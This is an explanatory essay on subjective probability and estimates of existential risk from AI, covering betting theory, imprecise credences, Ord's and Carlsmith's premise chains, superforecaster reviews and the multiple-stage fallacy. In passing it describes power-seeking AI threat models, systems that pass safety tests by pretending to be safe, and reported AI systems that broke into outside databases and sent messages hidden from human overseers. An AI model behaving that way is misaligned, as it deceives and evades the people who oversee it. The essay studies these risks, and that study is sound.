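# Subjective Probability and Estimates of Existential Risk from AI

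## What a personal probability is, and whether a one-off event can have one

P(doom) is the informal name for the probability a person gives to artificial intelligence causing an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a permanent loss of power to machines. Researchers, forecasters and executives have stated figures from well under 1% to above 95%. They do not all mean the same outcome or time period, and they have no past cases to count. Each is reporting a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. Philosophers and statisticians also call it a personal or subjective probability.

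Two of these credences come from people who assessed the same argument. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through the same three premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and arrived at 77%. Neither figure can be checked against a frequency. The absence of such a catastrophe by 2070 would not refute Soares, since things with a 77% chance fail to happen nearly one time in four. This raises the question of what the two numbers mean, and whether either man could be wrong.

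### Measuring belief by choice

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, gave the first modern account of personal probability in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. He measured the strength of a belief by how a person would act on it rather than by how confident they felt, because people often have no particular feeling about the things they are surest of. The simplest case is a bet. If you would pay at most 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, your credence in rain is 0.3.

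Bets for money measure credence only roughly, because a tenth million is worth less to most people than the first, and some people like gambling for its own sake. Ramsey therefore worked from preferences in general. He began with a proposition the person does not care about in itself, such as how a coin lands. If the person prefers prize A to prize B but does not mind which one goes with heads and which with tails, then heads has credence one half. Ramsey could then use this even gamble to measure values, since an outcome that the person would swap for it is midway in value between A and B. Other credences can be calculated from these values. Suppose the person is indifferent between X for certain and a gamble that gives Y if a claim is true and Z if it is false. The credence in the claim is then (X − Z)/(Y − Z). If Z is worth 0, Y is worth 100 and X is worth 30, the credence is again 0.3.

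The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached a similar theory and specified which sets of credences are acceptable. He called credences coherent if no set of bets at the corresponding prices loses for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states that anyone whose prices break the rules of probability is open to a set of bets that guarantees a loss. It also gives the converse, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved separately in 1955, that no such set of bets exists against someone whose prices obey the rules. The rules require that no credence is negative, that a certain truth gets 1, and that the credences of two mutually exclusive claims add up to the credence that one or the other is true.

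Suppose someone has credence 10% in an AI catastrophe this century and 80% in no catastrophe. To them, a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe is worth 10 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if there isn't is worth 80 cents, so they will sell the pair for 90 cents. One of the tickets has to pay, so the seller loses 10 cents whatever happens. When credences add up to more than 100%, the buyer is the one who is sure to lose. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on the subject, a buyer with credence 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its denial pays $1.02 for two tickets that together return exactly $1.

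Incoherence is better understood as a kind of inconsistency, as both Ramsey and de Finetti held, than as a way to lose money. The seller prices a certain dollar at 90 cents when it comes in two pieces and at a dollar when it comes whole. The lost 10 cents cannot be the real problem, because the seller can refuse to bet or might meet a bookmaker who takes the losing side. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that for every guaranteed loss there is a mirror-image guaranteed gain. In his 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey dropped the psychological interpretation of the theory altogether and treated it as a consistency condition on maximising expected utility, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability and then summed.

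A personal probability does not depend on repetition. De Finetti doubted the very idea of a "repeatable event", since nobody knows the full conditions of any one trial. *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* explains that he justified probabilities for single events by coherence alone. On this theory, a person can assign a probability to an AI catastrophe just as they can to rain tomorrow.

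Ramsey had sketched how to derive values and credences from preferences, and in 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage gave a full set of axioms for doing so. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) summarises the ingredients of Savage's theory: possible states of the world, consequences, acts that attach a consequence to each state, and a person's preferences among the acts. If the preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, they determine both a probability for the states and a utility for the consequences, and the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The basic idea is that if you would rather have a prize depend on rain than on a coin landing heads, you think rain is more likely than heads.

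Coherence rules out neither Carlsmith's 5% nor Soares's 77%. Carlsmith's estimate implies a 95% probability of no such catastrophe, and Soares's implies 23%. Each pair sums to one, so nobody can build a sure-loss set of bets against either man on that basis. Coherence does give us a way to measure how far apart they are. In odds, 5% is 1 to 19, and 77% is a little over 3 to 1. To move from the first to the second, Carlsmith would need evidence about 64 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. A gap that large comes from different views of the world, and it can be closed only by arguments about the world.

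### Betting on extinction

The catastrophe ticket in the example above has an obvious defect. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody collects on it.

The joke reflects a technical problem that economists call state-dependent utility. The betting method works only if a dollar is worth the same to the person whether or not the event happens. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, analyses a case that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks the chances are even. In the variation most relevant here, her death would devastate him so much that money would no longer mean anything to him, so he will stake nothing on it. An observer who follows Savage's method would conclude that Mr Smith gives her death probability zero, though his real credence is one half.

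Milder grief also distorts the credence inferred from Mr Smith's bets. Suppose his credence in his wife's death is one half, and each dollar would be worth half as much to him if she died. He would then bet as if his credence were one third. Choices reveal only the product of probability and utility, so an observer can always lower one and raise the other to match without changing any predicted choice. Baccelli stresses that preferences do not separate the two even when they satisfy all of Savage's postulates.

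Extinction raises the same problem for the betting test as the devastated husband's case, but for everyone. A person with 77% credence in extinction would pay nothing for a ticket that pays out after extinction, so on the betting test they would look the same as someone with zero credence.

People can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives, as Econlib (2012) described. Both payments then happen while people are alive to spend the money. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned of AI catastrophe for decades. According to the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In effect, Caplan paid 50 cents for each inflation-adjusted dollar he would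 receive if the world survives.

What credence does that imply? Let p be the credence that the world ends in time, and r the yearly interest rate after inflation. The repayment lies about thirteen years off, so its value today is 200/(1 + r)^13, and it falls due only with probability 1 − p. The bet breaks even when

100 = (1 − p) × 200/(1 + r)^13.

Yudkowsky gains, by his own lights, if his p is above the solution, and Caplan gains if his is below it.

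| Real interest rate | Credence at which the bet breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

The last row shows why Caplan said he was mainly betting on real interest rates staying below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles by 2030 without a bet. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the deal differed from any other loan. It differs only in the part of the repayment above the market return, so only that part tells us anything about the bettors' beliefs.

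Even so, the bet is a poor measure of either man's probability. It puts them on opposite sides of a threshold but doesn't show how far each is from it. Its terms count the world as not ended while any biological humans walk the Earth, so Caplan would win even if humans survived but permanently lost control. Yudkowsky might also default. He explained in the comments that the idea began partly as a joke. He had just lost two large bets, Caplan never seemed to lose any, and he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of survival. He wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part".

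Later bets of this kind have the same weakness. Caplan, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500 on the same date in 2030. Because interest has fewer years to build up, that bet breaks even at a credence closer to 50%. Colbourn also took €10,000 from Vasco Grilo in a bet that runs to the end of 2027. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027*, Colbourn gives a credence of about 90% in doom once human-level AI arrives, which he expected within five years. Grilo puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. Almost any terms would have suited both of them, so the terms are weak evidence of what either believes.

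### Whether the numbers are made up

If bets cannot determine these probabilities, perhaps nothing does. Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher who works on Bayesian methods and accepts them where there are data, raises this objection in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. Masrani criticizes the philosopher Toby Ord, who started from an expert view that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines a second expert who has surveyed the same literature and answers 0.00001%, and a third who says the chance is a thousand times greater than one half. Nobody has learned anything from this exchange, Masrani argues, because each expert has given a number instead of an argument. Requiring coherence would rule out only the third expert's figure, which is greater than 1 and so cannot be a probability.

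Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered this kind of objection in 2024 in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He first argues that words are too imprecise to replace numbers. Suppose a team of engineers concludes that a crewed landing on Mars by 2050 is "very unlikely". Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, but the three are clearly not equally unlikely. Giving a number, such as 5% for Mars, is simpler than inventing more phrases to distinguish them. The difference matters because space agencies would plan differently for a 5% chance and a 25% chance, though both could be called "unlikely".

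This part of the defence applies to any question, including extinction. Someone who says "unlikely" has made up just as much as someone who says 5%, and has been vaguer about it. Even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue against basing AI policy on such forecasts, accept in principle that one-off events can have subjective probabilities. But this part of the defence only concerns how an opinion is reported, and a clearly stated opinion can still be worthless.

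Alexander next addresses the worry that giving a probability claims knowledge the speaker lacks. He compares a fair coin, a coin that you suspect is biased without knowing which way, and an unknown process, perhaps a die, a roulette wheel or an election, whose outcomes someone has sorted into two bins labelled heads and tails without telling you which is which. The right credence in heads is 50% in all three cases, though you know a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unknown process. Alexander says that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence it is based on can ask.

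Two credences of 50% can respond differently to the same evidence. After ten heads in a row, your credence that the next flip will land heads should stay at 50% if you know the coin is fair, but rise well above 50% if you suspect it is biased and don't know which way. A decision-maker who can wait for more evidence, or pay for it, needs to know which kind of 50% they have. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin made this point in 1982 with three tennis matches in which you might give each player a 50% chance. In the first you know that the players are evenly matched, in the second you have heard of neither, and in the third you know that one is far better but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise belief describes their remedy, which was to attach a measure of reliability to each candidate probability. A defender of single numbers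 can reply that the difference already shows up in how the credence would respond to new evidence. That seems right, but someone who sees only the figure in a newspaper can't tell which kind it is.

Alexander also says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The comparison with coins is misleading here, because the answer depends on how the possible futures are divided. If they are divided into catastrophe and no catastrophe, and each is given equal probability, the probability of catastrophe is one half. If they are divided into extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither, it is two thirds. This matters little to Alexander's argument, which goes on to say that nobody is that ignorant. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, which is a reason to start with a low probability, but AI is more likely to do so than, for example, a new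 way of cracking walnuts. Alexander's own estimate of the probability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%.

Alexander's best evidence is the record of good forecasters. When Samotsvety, a team that wins forecasting contests, gives a president a 17% chance of impeachment, that figure differs from an arbitrary one such as 38%. Events to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on its numbers would beat one who picked numbers at random. If a critic insists that this is still not a real probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. Since each impeachment is itself a one-off event, this seems a decisive reply to the claim that probabilities for unrepeatable events are meaningless.

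The forecasting track record is much weaker support for any particular figure for AI catastrophe, because it consists of questions that resolved, most of them soon after someone asked them. The Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* sets out the conditions for extending that record to distant events. Forecasters would have to be well calibrated on near-term questions, which the best are. We would also need to know what in their thinking makes them so, and have reason to believe that the forces behind distant events resemble those behind near ones. The essay compares forecasting without meeting these conditions to playing poker without knowing the rules or what is in a deck of cards. Such a player could assign probabilities to hands, but would do better to ask how the game works. Masrani makes the related point that some people's skill at forecasting does not make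 a number from somebody else any less invented. Alexander concedes that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about Mars or impeachment, but still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held view.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

An older school holds that some lightly held views should not be expressed as single numbers. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that risk, where one can calculate the chances or estimate them from experience, differs in kind from uncertainty, where one cannot. Savage's axioms appeared to abolish the distinction by showing how to reduce uncertainty to risk. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg paradox, and the debate on subjective probabilities* recounts that decision theorists welcomed the axioms for that reason.

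In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg challenged Savage's theory with bets on the contents of urns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives one version, in which an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of the same people would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". Each choice favours the bet with known chances. But the first implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the reverse, so no single set of probabilities fits both. The pair of choices is irrational under Savage's theory, but Ellsberg thought it sensible. There is some doubt about how common the pattern is, and some theorists attribute it to a reasonable suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged it.

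An imprecise probability accommodates the pattern by replacing the single number with a set of probabilities. Red gets one third, and blue gets the whole range from zero to two thirds. One can picture a person's set as a committee whose members each hold a precise and coherent opinion. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended this view from the 1970s on, and Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gave it a full mathematical theory. Levi argued that even people who have no trouble reading their own minds may look clearly at the evidence and judge that any exact figure would be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

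A range of probabilities is an attractive way to describe the evidence on AI catastrophe, but it can leave a decision unsettled. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and averts a loss of 100 if the catastrophe would otherwise have come. Its expected saving is 100 times the probability of catastrophe, so it pays for itself only if that probability is above 1%. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about the probability, but both put it above 1%, so both would buy the safeguard. A committee whose members' estimates range from 0.4% to 12% would be split, because the safeguard has an expected net loss of 0.6 at the lowest estimate and an expected net gain of 11 at the highest. The range alone doesn't determine whether the committee should buy it.

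Levi's rule, which Seamus Bradley discusses alongside a more permissive one that Walley favoured, allows any option that at least one member ranks best. Here it allows either buying the safeguard or going without it. A stricter rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, judges each option by the member who expects the worst from it. Going without the safeguard then has an expected cost of 12 and buying it costs 1, so the rule requires buying it. Only the top of the range affects this result. Lowering the bottom from 0.4% to one in a million would not change it, but cutting the top to 0.9% would reverse it. People who disagreed about the right probability would therefore still have to settle who belongs on the committee.

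Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Elga imagines a person who is offered two bets on the same claim, one right after the other, and knows that both are coming. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. Anyone with a single credence will accept at least one bet, since the first is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%. But if the credence ranges from 10% to 80%, some members of the committee expect to lose on the first bet and others on the second. Levi's rule therefore permits the person to refuse each bet in turn, and the worst-case rule requires it. A person who refuses both gives up a certain $5. Elga concludes that a rational person has sharp credences,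 even when the evidence is thin.

The natural way to avoid refusing both bets is to choose between whole plans, since every member of the committee agrees that taking both beats refusing both. Elga objects that once the first bet is gone, the second has exactly the same payoffs as if the first had never existed, so it is odd that a past refusal should compel acceptance. Bradley and Katie Steele replied in 2014 that Elga's demands on rational choice are too strong, and that someone with imprecise credences can make a reasonable series of decisions without meeting them. The stakes in the example slightly favour their side. A person who settles on a sharp 10% takes the first bet, refuses the second and loses $10 if the claim turns out to be true, which is more than someone who refuses both bets gives up.

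## Estimates built from a chain of premises: Ord and Carlsmith

When there are no past cases to count, a forecaster can use conjunctive decomposition, which means splitting a claim into premises that must all be true, estimating the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplying the results. The arithmetic is sound because it follows from the rules that make credences coherent, but people dispute whether anyone can estimate the premises well. Toby Ord made a two-premise estimate of AI risk in 2020, and Carlsmith reached his 5% estimate in 2021 using six premises.

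### Ord's one in ten

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) contains a table of his best estimates of the chance that various hazards will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
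| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for more than half of the total. If the hazards are independent, the other entries together come to only about 9%.

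Ord explained the figures in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Humanity has survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk from them were 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion, so the true rate must be much lower. No such record constrains the AI estimate. Ord multiplied a 50% chance that someone creates something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future, which gives 10%. The first probability relies on expert opinion about AI progress, but the second is Ord's own judgement.

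Ord doesn't think his book would force a reader to accept these numbers. He published them because it seemed almost irresponsible to call a risk "serious" for a whole book without giving a number. The estimates allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, he would put the total risk at about one in three.

Ord writes in the table's caption that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives his one in ten for AI a range of about 3% to 30%. MichaelA, a forum writer who reviewed the table in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, thought this range surprisingly narrow for a subject where even the order of magnitude is in doubt. A commenter replied that the factor of three may only reflect rounding. Rounding to the nearest power of ten changes a number by at most a factor of the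 square root of ten, or about 3.2. Ord concentrates on an AI that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power to machines. MichaelA couldn't tell whether the estimate for "unaligned AI" includes these.

In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gave no new numbers and said that "none of them have moved that far". He thought climate risk was down and nuclear risk was up. The picture for AI was mixed, because companies were racing but governments had begun to pay attention. He saw both good and bad in the shift to language models. On the good side, these models had absorbed a great deal about human values and were not inherently agents, and Ord thought they might level off near the human abilities in their training text. Developments since then have weakened that last hope. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) describes a year of much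 more capable AI agents and AI-driven breakthroughs across mathematics and computer science.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Ord's second step covers everything that might happen after machines overtake people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke that step down. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy or persuasion.
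- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans.

Carlsmith expects such a system to have a reason to seek power whatever its objective, because power helps with most objectives. The six premises all concern the period up to 2070, and each credence is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

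1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
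5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity: 40%.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith found the third premise the hardest to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, because developers select systems by how they behave and don't directly control the systems' objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. Training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve that, and tests might catch most of the failures. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, though Carlsmith thought this a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be watching for.

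Carlsmith gives the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false, largely because he expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars in damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the end of human control. A disaster of that size could bring recalls, new laws and international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. He says he has thought little about the sixth.

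Carlsmith attaches many cautions to the result. He doesn't consider the premises precise enough for a prediction market. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. When he entered low and high values for every premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. He also suspects that detailed pictures of the future tend to be wrong. The 5% leaves out catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, for which he would add a percentage point or two.

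In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises' probabilities he had changed.

### What AI progress does to the chain

A written-out chain lets a reader change one premise and see how the total changes. Carlsmith's credences for the first two premises, 65% and 80%, both look far too low now, with more than forty years left before 2070. On the first, he gives scientific research as an example of a task that confers power, and AI systems now produce major results in mathematics. Strategic awareness is harder to observe, but *My P(doom) is 17.42%* mentions systems that broke into outside databases and sent each other messages designed to be invisible to human overseers. Carlsmith allowed a 20% chance that the second premise was false, mainly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out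 not to be very useful, so that collections of specialised systems would do the work instead. Companies have since put AI agents to work on a large scale.

If both premises are treated as certain and the other four probabilities stay the same, the estimate becomes 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099, or about 10%. AI progress can therefore at most about double Carlsmith's original estimate through these two premises. A higher estimate requires raising the probability of at least one of the other four.

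There is reason to think those would move too. When Carlsmith gave the third premise 40%, he noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems want. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, most of that time would be lost. More hopefully, *My P(doom) is 17.42%* treats recent loss-of-control incidents as evidence that danger will come gradually, with a chance to react, though it still gives humans only a 30% chance of identifying and stopping a misaligned system in time.

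### What the reviewers changed

Nate Soares worked from the three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that APS systems arrive, 35% that making them safe is difficult and 20% that they disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale, for a total of about 4.6%. Soares gives the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. The totals differ by a factor of about 17. The first premise, which concerns timing, contributes a factor of only 1.3, the second 2.7 and the third nearly 5.

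*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives Soares's reasons for the third figure. He expects some AI systems to be able to kill everyone quickly, for example with self-spreading nanomachines, and thinks the main obstacle to building these is the high-quality thinking required. He also expects this ability to arrive abruptly, because a design that is 90% right doesn't produce nanomachines that are 90% as effective, and a million hours of work by six-year-olds can't replace a hundred thousand hours by trained software engineers. Carlsmith found the second comparison more convincing than the first. He replied that the earliest aeroplanes were poor and improved steadily, and that nanotechnology that almost works might also do a good deal. If Carlsmith is right, there would be failures to learn from before the fatal one, and his 20% is easier to defend.

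The other large review came from superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for it. The forecasters worked alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, and made their last updates in May 2023. Carlsmith published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table adds running products; each is the probability that all the premises up to that point are true.

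| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

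Halfway down the table, the superforecasters' cumulative probability is twice Carlsmith's. They thought it more likely than he did that APS systems would be built and that safe ones would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. But they thought it less likely that the world would then fail to contain the damage. The biggest gap is on the fifth premise, where Carlsmith's credence is eight times theirs.

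The superforecasters' overall answer was 1%, five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their medians for the separate premises. This mismatch isn't necessarily an error, because medians of separate answers don't have to multiply to the median of the total. In a second set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Those multiply to 2.4%, though for a longer period and a looser description of the outcome. The same group can therefore be quoted at 0.2%, 1% or 2.4%, depending on how the question is asked.

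Carlsmith moved his estimate only a little toward the superforecasters'. Their written reviews hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their record on long-range questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. He also saw less reason to defer to them on the sixth premise, which he regards as largely a question of ethics. That is fair, but replacing their 40% on that premise with his 95% raises their product only to 0.5%. He did accept that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him somewhat less worried.

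### The multiple-stage fallacy

The survey also asked the superforecasters whether splitting the question into stages had pushed their answers down. This worry goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as an example. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him about a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 1.6%, which Silver reported as 2%.

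By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at about 74%. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver later wrote, "we basically got the Republican race wrong". Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure might have been reasonable in August, since Trump's success surprised many people. He objects to the stages, and identifies three faults.

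The first is failing to condition on the earlier steps. Suppose there was a 50% chance in 2015 that Trump had deep support among Republican voters, and that he would pass each stage with probability 90% if he had it and 10% if he didn't. Before the race starts, his chance at any one stage is 50%, just as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six is half of 0.9 to the sixth power, plus a negligible amount for the case without deep support, or about 27%. Multiplying six 50% figures gives too low an answer because each win is evidence of deep support, which makes the next win more likely. After four wins, deep support is almost certain and his chance of passing the last two stages is 81%. Yudkowsky adds that people who know they should condition still don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their estimates less than experiencing it.

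The second fault is that people are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. Six steps at 90% each give a final probability of 53%, while six at 70% give 12%. Few people can reliably tell a 70% step from a 90% one, and anyone who has read about overconfidence will be tempted to choose the lower figure. Someone who wants a low final probability can also keep adding steps.

The third is leaving out alternative routes, and so treating an optional step as a necessary one. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention. Yudkowsky didn't think omitted routes mattered much to Silver's forecast, but Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, points out that Trump won so many delegates that no fight took place.

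Carlsmith avoids the crude form of the first fault, because all his credences are explicitly conditional. It is harder to say whether he adjusted them enough. Judging the fifth premise means imagining a world where developers have deployed dangerous systems, earlier accidents have failed to stop them, and the damage has passed a trillion dollars. Such a world probably has careless companies and weak governments, which should raise the credence. But a trillion-dollar disaster would also be the strongest warning yet, and the response to it could lower the credence. Trump's stages had no counterpart to this, since winning one primary didn't alert anyone who could cancel the next. The fallacy is therefore a reason to re-examine Carlsmith's 40%, but it doesn't establish that the right number is higher.

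The second fault could greatly affect his total. Carlsmith's six credences have a geometric mean of about 61%, and raising each to 90% would make the total about ten times as large. Soares thought his own estimate of 77% was probably too low, partly because he had not properly allowed for the fallacy.

A starker case is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 entry by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. They put the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043 below 1%. They broke this outcome into many events that must all happen, starting with a 60% chance that researchers find the necessary algorithms in time. With that many events, the result can be tiny even if no single estimate is extreme. Ten steps at 63% each multiply to just under 1%, and ten at 90% multiply to 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves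 said the result was much lower than their intuition.

They had tried to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, they assumed that a world close to this kind of AI would have much cheaper chips, and also a higher risk of disruption from war and regulation. One reader asked what the 60% covered and why they then multiplied it by ten other factors, since later steps seemed to count the risk of the algorithms failing again. Another objection was that AI could speed up its own arrival. They replied that an AGI can't help to build the chips and power plants needed to train it, though earlier and weaker systems might. That answers part of the objection, but weaker systems that already do original mathematics could help a good deal. As of 2026, the estimate's 2043 deadline is still years away, and the estimate requires much more capable AI than Carlsmith's first premise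 does.

### In defence of splitting the question

Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning this way. He had ridiculed Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), and Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Kaufman wanted cryonics to work, had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up, and had made each step conditional on the earlier ones. He argues that someone estimating something large and uncertain has little to go on, and that listing the steps at least makes them think about each one.

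A long chain of premises doesn't have to produce a small probability. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* considers eleven claims, any one of which would avert doom if true, and still arrives at 42%, which requires an average probability of about 92% that each claim is false. The figure in the title is lower only because the essay then averages this result with a superforecaster median of 0.88%, giving the median 60% of the weight.

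Carlsmith anticipated the objection and tried to test it. If the number of premises were lowering his estimate, a shorter argument should give a higher one, but his three-premise version also comes to about 5%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had spent a long time with the six premises and deliberately made the numbers consistent. He says himself that the exercise probably doesn't do much to remove bias. Soares's three figures are better evidence that the choice of premises doesn't explain the two men's disagreement, because he put very different numbers into the same short argument.

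Carlsmith also replies that people can overlook how much an undivided claim requires. Someone asked directly whether AI will disempower humanity by 2070 might say 20% without noticing that this depends on five separate premises. If they would give each premise a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, their probability for all five should be about 8%. The chain may be biased downwards and the direct answer upwards, and we can't tell from the mismatch alone which of them to correct.

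*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many routes to the same outcome can also inflate a probability. Ten independent routes to catastrophe at 1% each give a total of about 10%, while ten at 5% each give 40%, and a guess about an event that has never happened could easily be off by that much. Carlsmith's appendix has a similar list, but of routes to safety. He rewrote his premises as six ways humanity could avoid the catastrophe, each considered only if the previous ones had failed, and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. This is the same calculation that gave his original 5%, so a reader who thinks the list makes escape look too easy is making Yudkowsky's objection.

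## Public statements and surveys, and how to combine the answers

Most people who state a p(doom) give only a number, in an interview or a social media post, whereas Carlsmith and Ord explained how they reached theirs. The term started as half-joking shorthand among people who discussed AI risk online, and it became widely known in 2023, when prominent researchers began to warn the public about AI.

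In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, posted that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". This estimate is unusually clear because it includes both an outcome and a deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates the claim as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens ten years to about four.

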